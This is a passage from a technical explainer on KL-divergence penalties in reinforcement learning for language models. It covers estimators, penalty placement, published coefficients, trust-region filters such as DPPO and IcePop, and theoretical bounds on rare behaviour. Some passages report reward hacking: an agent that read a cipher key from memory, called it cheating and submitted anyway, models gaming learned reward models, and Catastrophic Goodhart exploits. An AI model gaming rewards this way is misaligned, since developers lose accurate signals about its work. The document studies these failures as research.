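k2 = ½ (ln r)²

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is correct. But k1 is negative whenever the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, and the positive and negative values largely cancel, which leaves a noisy average. k2 is never negative and is much less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples, this keeps the average correct while removing much of the noise.

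Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves, where the true KL has a formula. The standard deviations here are multiples of the true KL:

| Estimator | Bias at KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias at KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At a KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3.

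Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that k3 can become very unstable when the two models differ a lot. For instance, if the policy in the two-token example raises one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.999, the true KL is 0.69 nats. The common token gives a k1 of 0.69 but a k3 of only 0.19. The rare token, which appears about once in a thousand samples, gives a k3 of about 493 and supplies most of the average. A batch of a few hundred samples usually contains no rare tokens, so its k3 estimate is 0.19 nats instead of 0.69. A controller with a target of 0.5 would then lower β when it should raise it.

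Some of this noise is avoidable. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so with enough memory, a trainer can calculate the exact KL at each position instead of estimating it from the one token the policy sampled. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator from Amini and colleagues uses this idea but still averages over sampled responses. In *PowerGenie*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026) also summed over all possible actions when they trained a model to design power converters.

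All three estimators require tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities the trainer is using. According to PyTorch's TorchRL documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 does not estimate KL in either direction when the tokens come from any other source. For example, if the two-token policy gives its more probable token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer always picks that token, k1 gives 0.59 nats and k3 gives 0.14, while the true KL is 0.37.

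### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, and DeepSeek-R1 both used k3 this way.

The two placements can push the policy in different directions. A change to the policy alters the log-ratio of each response, and it also alters how often the policy writes that response. For an estimator k with the correct average, the full gradient has a term for each effect:

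∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇ ln π(y)]

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Liu and colleagues worked out what this means for each estimator. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, then tested four of the combinations on language models:

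| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | Correct for a single choice | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient of KL(reference, policy) | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |

k1 fails in the loss because the reference model's probability does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it disappears on differentiation. What remains averages zero and adds only noise. k2 is the reverse case, a biased estimate of KL whose gradient is correct.

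The two-token example also helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. k3 is 0.14 for the token whose probability has risen to 0.9 and 2.39 for the token whose probability has fallen to 0.1. Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalises the less likely token more, which pushes the policy further from the reference model.

With k3 in the loss, the penalty does pull the policy back, but it limits KL in the opposite order. Tang and Munos give the formula for the best policy under that penalty, which is β · reference probability/(λ − reward), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a β of 1 gives:

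| Penalty | First response | Second response | Third response | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.12 nats |
| k3 in the loss | 0.445 | 0.088 | 0.467 | 1.48 nats |

The same β allows about twelve times as much divergence. KL(reference, policy) mainly penalises a policy for lowering the probability of text that the reference model often writes, so a rare response can gain a lot of probability with little penalty.

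Using k3 in the loss also produces an uneven penalty. It weights each sample's gradient by 1 − r, but the correct weight is −ln r. For the policy at 0.999, the rare token gets a weight of −499 instead of −6.2. For tokens that the policy strongly favours, the weight can never exceed 1, however far the policy has moved. Most updates therefore apply a weak penalty, and an occasional one applies an enormous penalty.

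### Does the difference matter in practice?

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Using the k1 estimator in the reward outperformed using k3 in the loss on every evaluation. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, a subject outside its training. For Llama, the gain was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

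These comparisons used the same β for both penalties but did not match KL, which can differ considerably at the same β. A higher β lowered scores under both penalties, so part of the gain may come from a looser limit on the policy rather than a more accurate gradient. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept KL(reference, policy) lower, as expected from theory, but they did not think this explained the difference in scores.

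Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, training looked almost the same as with no penalty. In Shah and colleagues' tests, k1 in the loss made Llama unstable at three of the four values of β, so the harm from the added noise seems to depend on the model and settings. Liu and colleagues also found that k2 in the loss kept the policy's probabilities closer to the reference model's than k3 did, and rewards varied less with k2.

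Their proof that k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward treats a whole response as one choice. Training code usually applies the loss token by token, and Tang and Munos show that this leaves out part of the gradient. An early token can lead the response into text where the two models' probabilities differ greatly, but a token-by-token loss never penalises the early token for that. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A penalty in the reward does this automatically if the algorithm credits each token with all later rewards.

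When an older version of the policy wrote the responses, each sample also needs a weight that reflects how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. PPO's probability ratio supplies this weight when the penalty is in the reward, but Liu and colleagues note that GRPO-style code usually omits it when the penalty is in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* examines which weight each variant needs. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. That gradient is still biased on old data, but generally less so than the gradients of k1 and k3.

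### Published coefficients and targets

Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes how practice moved from the 2019 controller to a small fixed β, and then, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL term at all. The values that researchers have published vary widely:

| Date | Work | Setting | Unit of KL and placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | β of 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries; targets of 6 to 10 nats for style | Whole response, in the reward |
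| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | β of 0.05 | Whole response, in the reward |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) | Best β around 0.01 to 0.02 | Whole response, in the reward |
| September 2025 | *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | Target of 0.03; β stays between 0.02 and 0.15 | GRPO; unit not specified |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues | β of 0.5 | Each token, in the loss |
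| 2025 | Shah and colleagues | β of 0.05 to 1; 0.005 in asynchronous runs | Sum over tokens, in the reward or the loss |
| 2026 | open-instruct, as described by Lambert | β of 0.05 | Each token, in the loss |
| 2026 | *Pixelis* | Target of 0.10 to 0.20 nats | Average per token |
| March 2026 | Gao and colleagues | Target of 0.1; β starts at 0.01 and stays between 0.0001 and 10 | Sum over all possible actions |

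Open-instruct and Stiennon and colleagues both use a β of 0.05, but for different penalties. In open-instruct, β multiplies a KL estimate in the loss, while Stiennon and colleagues used it to multiply a log-ratio in the reward. The two penalties can lead to different policies even when everything else matches.

The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a variance of 1, whereas scores from a checker that awards 0 or 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which doubles the effect of the reward if half the answers pass and multiplies it by 3.3 if a tenth pass. This division also rescales a penalty inside the reward, but not one in the loss, so a loss penalty with a fixed β is relatively weaker on questions that the model nearly always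 gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

Response length affects KL targets more than it affects β. GRPO's original loss divides both the reward term and the penalty by response length, so their balance does not change. But the meaning of a KL target depends on whether it is measured per token or over the whole response. The target of 0.03 in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* would let a 500-token response diverge by 15 nats if it is an average per token, but by only 0.03 nats if it is a total, which would hardly let the policy move.

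### What happened to the controller

The 2019 controller survives in several libraries. TorchRL still offers it, as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documents, with three main settings: a starting β, a target and a "horizon" that controls how quickly β changes. LightRFT, another training library, provides both an adaptive and a fixed version. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, each update multiplies β by

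1 + error × (steps taken/horizon)

with the error limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2, as in the original.

Two controllers with the same target can respond at very different speeds, depending on the multiplier applied to the error. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1, so β needed about 35 updates to double. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) copied their rule for a range of language tasks but generally used 0.2, which cuts the time to about 18 updates. With a horizon of 10,000 and 256 steps per update, the multiplier is 0.0256 and doubling takes about 135 updates. Someone who copies a target from a paper also needs to copy the multiplier to get similar behaviour.

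Other libraries have dropped the controller. Lambert reports that Hugging Face's widely used TRL library still had it in version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite removed it. Prime-RL, a library for asynchronous training, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely, according to Shah and colleagues.

Some researchers still adapt β with other rules. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* uses one that leaves β unchanged while KL is within a band around the target, so it resembles the doubling rule from Schulman and colleagues more than the 2019 controller. It changes β by a smaller factor, 1.5, but could still oscillate as the doubling rule can. One increase in β could take KL from 0.037 to about 0.016, which is below the band, so the rule would then lower β again.

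### How people pick a number

Practitioners inherit many values from earlier work. *GenPO* (2025), a method for robot control, took the settings for its PPO baseline from a software library, including a KL target of 0.01 nats per update, and gave the new method the same target to keep the comparison fair. TRPO used the same figure as its limit in 2015, and 0.01 was also the best of the three adaptive targets in the original PPO experiments. Sharing a default helps isolate the effect of a new method, but it doesn't show that 0.01 suits either method or the task.

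The follow-up, *GenPO++* (2026), adjusts the learning rate to control KL and uses a slightly larger target when the robot has many joints to control. The paper's reason is that a small target makes updates too cautious and may limit exploration. The measured KL also covers extra variables that the robot never acts on, so it is an upper bound on the KL of the actual actions. A given target is therefore stricter than it would be for the actions alone.

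Small sweeps are the main alternative to default values of β. The InstructGPT team compared values by human ratings, and Shah and colleagues compared four values by accuracy. Sweeps often leave the best value uncertain. In Shah and colleagues' main tests, the lowest nonzero β did best, so an even lower value might have done better. A controller can also help find a fixed value, as it did for Zentner and colleagues.

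Practitioners also watch the KL curve during training, even when they do not penalise KL. Lambert's lecture shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates, which Lambert considers healthy. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so a clearly nonzero KL before the first update points to a mismatch in how the software computes the two models' probabilities. A slightly negative estimate may just be noise if it comes from k1, but k3 can never be negative.

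The published reasons for particular values rarely involve safety. The aim was to compare runs in Ziegler and colleagues' work, to improve human ratings in InstructGPT, and to speed up learning in *GenPO++*. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* presents its adaptive penalty as protection against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers want, but the appendix that lists the settings gives no measurement to support a target of 0.03. None of these papers justifies its values with a test of how often harmful behaviour appears at different levels of KL, although companies may run such tests without publishing them.

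Choosing β by task scores also tends to favour a weak penalty. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, accuracy rose as β fell. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the model trained with no penalty scored highest. A sweep based on those scores alone would select the smallest β available, even if the model's behaviour changed in ways the benchmarks do not measure.

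## Why did many reasoning and agent recipes drop the reference penalty?

In 2025, several developers of reasoning models set β to zero. By 2026, prominent recipes for agents, which call tools over many steps to complete a task, had done the same. These recipes still limit how far the policy moves, but from the policy that generated the training data rather than from the reference policy.

### The case for β = 0

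In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to score. A checker that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well whichever policy wrote the answer. Lambert therefore considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

This argument depends on how hard the checker is to fool. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that use a computer's command line, each with automatic tests. They later had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests so weak that an agent could pass without finishing the job, and found that another 10.9% gave away the answer. The researchers then repaired most of the tasks. A checker for mathematics answers is much harder to fool than tests like these.

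A second argument is that learning to reason at length moves the policy far from its starting point, so a penalty holds back learning. In theory, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time could solve it every time at a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, however long the response. But training also changes the model's style, the length of its answers and many incidental word choices. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. If β is 0.05 and the penalty is summed over the whole response, the penalty is 5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

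The reference model also uses memory and compute. A 9-billion-parameter copy takes up 18 GB at 16-bit precision. It also has to process every training response, which adds roughly a third to the computation of one training pass but nothing to the computation needed to generate the responses.

### From mathematics to agents

Two papers from March 2025 helped make β = 0 common. *DAPO* (2025) kept GRPO's clipping, with separate upper and lower limits, but removed the KL term because a long-reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, removed the term because a checker stays reliable as the policy moves and because training then doesn't need to run the reference model. In July, *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the term.

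Some recipes kept the reference penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), also from March, used one while training a range of open models. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites large recipes that dropped the penalty and others that kept it, including DeepSeek-R1.

Mittal and colleagues also tested different values of β on mathematics problems, and lower values gave better and more stable results. Their reference was a sharpened version of the starting model, so the test does not show how an ordinary penalty would have performed. They also trained two 3-billion-parameter models with no penalty, and each model's final checkpoint scored within 0.1 points of its best earlier one on the Math-500 benchmark. These runs used short responses of at most 2,048 tokens, all sampled from the current policy.

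According to Lambert, the Chinese company Z.ai removed the penalty for its 2026 model GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement". He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

For TMax, Ivison and colleagues tried a small penalty before settling on β = 0. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The penalty made the collapse less severe but also lowered the overall reward. They do not report the coefficient or the size of either effect alongside this finding, so we cannot tell from it whether a weaker penalty would have kept some of the stability with a smaller loss of reward. Without a penalty, the recipe raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 16.1% to 28.8%.

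### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even when β is zero. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.90, one correct answer with probability 0.09 and another with probability 0.01. A policy that learns from its own outputs samples the first correct answer nine times as often as the second, so it is more likely to settle on the first. If it ends up always giving that answer, KL(policy, reference) is 2.41 nats. Supervised training on examples of only the second answer would produce a model that is also always correct, but its KL would be 4.61 nats.

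Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) studied this tendency in *RL's Razor*. As Lambert describes it, they found that among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model, which also keep more of their earlier abilities. Training on the policy's own samples accounted for the whole difference from supervised training. KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot (R² = 0.96), but this was measured in a small network that classified images of digits, not in a language model.

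The researchers measured KL(reference, policy) on the new task, the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty. This order suits a study of forgetting because it rises mainly when the policy becomes less likely to give responses that the original model often gave.

The result does not bound how far reinforcement learning can move a policy or show that adding a penalty would reduce forgetting. Forgetting here means doing worse on earlier tasks, so a model could keep all its old skills and still learn to cheat on new tasks.

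Lambert also cites a navigation experiment in which researchers trained models on compass directions and tested them on "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the altered task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

### Drift from the policy that wrote the data

Large training systems usually run the policy in two programs, a fast inference engine that writes the responses and a trainer that computes the gradients. Because of rounding and differences in code, the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when they use identical parameters. Engineers call this the training-inference, or sampler-trainer, mismatch.

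Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy that generated the data and the one being trained. The inference engine keeps generating responses while the trainer updates the policy, so some responses come from older parameters. TMax allowed a lag of up to four steps. Taking several gradient steps on each batch widens the gap further.

Small differences add up over long tasks. A divergence of 0.0001 nats per token comes to 6.6 nats over 65,536 tokens, the longest response allowed in TMax. Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased after 10 agent turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Computing Qwen 3.5's last layer at 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest mismatches.

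Engineers at Microsoft (2026) point out that a tool's output can put an agent in situations the reference model would rarely have reached. Training can become unstable in those situations while the overall KL still looks normal.

A reference penalty does not directly address the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer, because the two can assign different probabilities to the same token however far the policy is from its starting point. The problem is closer to the one that motivated TRPO, in which data from an old policy no longer predict how a new policy will perform. Here, however, the two policies differ even before the first gradient step.

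### How DPPO limits the drift

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which TMax later adopted. It replaces PPO's limit on probability ratios with a limit on divergence. For each token in a response, the method works as follows:

1. Take the probability that the inference engine gave the token when it wrote it, and the probability that the trainer gives it now.
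2. Estimate how far the two distributions differ. The simplest version takes the absolute difference between the two probabilities.
3. Check whether the update would widen the gap. It would if the response scored above average and the token is already more probable than when the engine wrote it, or if the response scored below average and the token is already less probable.
4. If the update would widen the gap and the difference already exceeds a limit, set the token's gradient to zero. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

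The simple estimate approximates total variation (TV), the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The following examples from Qi and colleagues show how it differs from clipping. They use a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a TV limit of 0.15.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Under clipping | Difference | Under DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Cannot rise further | 0.0099 | Can rise further |
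| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Can fall further | 0.19 | Cannot fall further |

Clipping stops the first change, which moves about 1% of the probability, and allows the second, which moves 19%. DPPO would allow both changes at the limit of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger experiments. Their KL version, with a limit of 0.05 nats, would still stop the second change, which has a KL divergence of about 0.18 nats.

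Like clipping, the simple estimate uses only the sampled token, so it misses shifts in probability between other tokens. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most probable tokens and would detect most of these shifts, but it performed about the same.

### What the experiments found

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve them all. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed, even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

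Qi and colleagues found that the limit in DPPO worked only when they measured the policy's movement from the probabilities the inference engine had used. Many training systems instead recompute the old policy's probabilities in the trainer, which hides the mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine. Training collapsed when they switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

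Very few updates caused the instability. The researchers started from a method with no limit and blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a token in a below-average response after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. Training was still unstable when the threshold was raised to 0.8.

In five larger mathematics experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. Ivison and colleagues found that DPPO also reduced the extent of collapse in TMax, but they still describe their training as unstable.

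Two later papers criticise details of DPPO. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) objects that DPPO, like PPO's clipping, abruptly cuts off a token's gradient and then does nothing to bring the token back towards the policy that gathered the data. Its alternative weakens updates that move away from that policy and strengthens those that move back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO uses divergence to measure how far the policy has moved but still judges the direction from the sampled token's ratio.

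*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends trust-region theory to a broad family of divergences. Its experimental results were highly sensitive to which divergence was used and how it was estimated, whereas Qi and colleagues saw little difference among the four combinations they tried.

### IcePop and similar filters

GLM-5 uses a filter called IcePop, which treats the mismatch separately from the policy update:

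1. Take the probability that the inference engine gave a token.
2. Compute the probability that the trainer gives the same token with the parameters from before the update.
3. Divide the second by the first. If the ratio lies within a set interval around 1, keep the token and weight its gradient by the ratio. If not, set the gradient to zero.

Ordinary clipping then limits the update itself. Lambert reports that Kimi's developers use an interval on the logarithm of the ratio for a similar purpose.

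Because IcePop uses a ratio, it has the same bias as clipping. With limits of one half and two, for example, it would drop a token with a probability of 0.00001 in the engine and 0.00003 in the trainer but keep one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, even though the absolute difference is far larger. But IcePop checks the mismatch between engine and trainer directly, so the collapse that Qi and colleagues saw when they recomputed the old probabilities is not evidence against it.

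### What a reference penalty can still do

Like other limits on single updates, these filters do not limit the total distance from the starting model, which matters when the reward is flawed. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model with a learned reward model. After 150 steps, its length-controlled win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. By step 450, the reward had climbed from 51 to 70. Although DPPO kept the updates stable, later versions of the model did worse on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

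Similar behaviour can still occur when training with a checker. In a light check of their 9-billion-parameter model, trained at β = 0, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory, described this as cheating and submitted the answer anyway. Both attempts scored zero, and the researchers did not test whether a reference penalty would have prevented them.

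A reference penalty is also of limited use for keeping answers varied. At the penalised optimum, two correct answers with the same reward keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model strongly favours one of them, so does the trained policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings inherently reduce variety, including weak penalties combined with equal rewards for every correct answer.

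Developers who want some protection at a lower price have options between a uniform penalty and none. Long runs can keep the penalty and periodically reset the reference, as in ProRL. Another option is to vary the penalty from token to token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiply each token's penalty by a measure of the reference model's certainty, raised to a chosen power:

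certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy

When the reference model splits its probability evenly between two possible tokens, the certainty is zero and the policy can change without penalty. The certainty rises to 0.92 when the reference model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, so most of the penalty remains.

They tested the weighted penalty on an 85-million-parameter model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and then had to learn eight. Its success depended on a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit, and the reference model was unusually uncertain there. An ordinary penalty often pulled those tokens back towards their original probabilities. The weighted penalty let the model learn them, which clearly improved accuracy. It would not help where the reference model is confidently wrong, because it stays strong there.

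## What can a limit on divergence guarantee in principle?

A limit on KL(policy, reference) applies to every policy within it, however training produced that policy, so some guarantees hold without knowing the reward or the optimiser. These guarantees are weak for rare behaviour. They also only limit change from the reference model, so a policy can keep any faults that model already has.

### How common can a rare behaviour become?

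Sort all possible responses to a prompt into those that show some behaviour and those that do not. Let q be the probability of the behaviour under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

and it can never exceed the KL divergence between the full distributions. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives a short derivation. The full divergence equals the yes-or-no divergence plus two further terms, which measure how the two models differ within each group of responses. Neither term can be negative.

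Solving for p gives the highest probability that each limit allows:

| Probability under the reference | Limit of 0.1 nats | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |

A policy can reach these values by making every response that shows the behaviour more likely by the same factor, so no stronger guarantee follows from KL alone. A limit of 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to become 12,000 times as common. Starting from a reference model in which the behaviour is a thousand times rarer helps little, because the formula depends on the logarithm of q.

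A rate of 1.2% might be acceptable for a mild fault, but it would be disastrous if the fault were an agent deleting its user's files. KL does not measure severity, so a harmless change of wording uses as much of the limit as sabotage does if the probabilities are the same. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour at most doubles, the limit would have to be about 0.0000004 nats.

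Such a limit would also prevent nearly all useful learning. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to correct answers, to find the minimum divergence needed to reach a given success rate. Raising a success rate from 25% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.14 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of another behaviour from one in a million to about 1.6%.

Some papers use simpler versions of the bound. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that KL is at least p ln(p/q) − p, which is almost exact when p is small. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the rate of harmful responses with Pinsker's inequality. Even the sharpest form of that inequality allows p to exceed q by up to √(KL/2), which is 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats, so it is a poor guide to rare behaviour.

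All these figures are worst cases. Training systematically makes a behaviour more common only if the behaviour, or something that comes with it, raises the reward.

### What the bound leaves open

If the reference model misbehaves on 5% of requests, a policy with zero divergence from it also misbehaves on 5%, and a policy with a divergence of 0.1 nats could misbehave on as many as 17%. Developers rarely know how often the reference model misbehaves severely. If they see no severe misbehaviour in 10,000 samples, they can rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and a divergence of 0.1 nats could raise a rate of 3 in 10,000 to 2.8%.

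The guarantee also depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. GRPO's usual penalty reduces KL(reference, policy). A limit of 0.1 nats on this quantity allows a behaviour that the reference model never shows to reach a probability of 9.5%.

Training code also averages KL over prompts. If the policy diverges by 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, the average is 0.1 nats. A one-in-a-million behaviour could then appear in 76% of responses to those prompts. The overall rate would be 0.76%, within the 1.2% ceiling, but a user who sends one of those prompts would usually see the behaviour. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this, but only for the prompts the trainer checks. A prompt that never appears in training doesn't affect the measured average, and *ThinkSafe* notes that its analysis does not show that safety carries over to different prompts.

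The guarantee also applies to the true KL, whereas estimates from samples can miss rare outcomes. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model but appears in 1% of the policy's responses, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

### How far can the average reward move?

A similar bound applies to rewards. Suppose the reference model's rewards have Gaussian-like tails with scale σ, so extreme scores are about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or rarer. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that no policy can then change the average reward by more than σ√(2KL). The bound follows from the formula for the best penalised policy:

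1. For any β, expected reward minus β · KL is at most β ln Z, where Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/β).
2. If we measure rewards from the reference model's average, Gaussian-like tails mean that ln Z is at most σ²/(2β²).
3. The gain in reward is therefore at most β · KL + σ²/(2β), whatever the value of β.
4. This is smallest at β = σ/√(2KL), where it equals σ√(2KL).

With σ = 1, a limit of 0.1 nats allows a gain of up to 0.45, and a limit of 10 nats allows up to 4.5. Doubling the possible gain requires four times the divergence. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the best policy reaches the bound exactly when rewards follow a bell curve. Mroueh also gives a bound for rewards with somewhat heavier tails, which has an extra term proportional to KL.

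The same bound limits how far average quality can fall. If the true quality of responses has Gaussian-like tails, a divergence of 10 nats can lower the average by at most 4.5σ. The average response could still be as bad as the worst of about 260,000 responses from the reference model.

The bound does not show whether a higher proxy reward makes responses better or worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit restricts how much damage a flawed reward can do but does not correct the reward.

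### Catastrophic Goodhart

The square-root bound fails when extreme rewards are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. Its results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For example, suppose the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, and we want to add at least 10 to the average:

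| Threshold t | Reference scores above t | Policy scores above t | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

As t grows, the policy gets the same gain from rarer and more extreme responses, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the probability of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the policy in the first row would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

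These policies behave like the reference model almost all the time. If true quality is light-tailed, a small KL divergence cannot move its average far from the reference model's. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing useful despite an enormous reward. The theorem does not imply that the rare responses are dangerous.

By contrast, a weaker penalty is better when quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. The best policy's true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, because exp(reward/β) is a product of one factor for quality and another for error, so favouring high rewards still favours high quality.

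Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the error is large for responses of middling quality and zero for the rest. Selecting for higher and higher scores then picks responses that are at most one standard deviation better than average. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why researchers observe over-optimisation even with light-tailed reward models.

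An adaptive KL controller does not solve the problem of heavy-tailed error. A finite KL target caps true quality when quality is light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues expect the improvement to be close to zero. Their informal argument considers a policy that can adjust its ordinary quality, how often it exploits the error, and how severely. Once exploitation supplies most of the reward, the policy gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting the error less often. They do not prove this as a theorem about any controller.

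### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, although the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

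The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with meaningless tokens, and the rewards became heavy-tailed under a KL penalty. A reward model can therefore look safe on ordinary text but not on the text a policy learns to produce.

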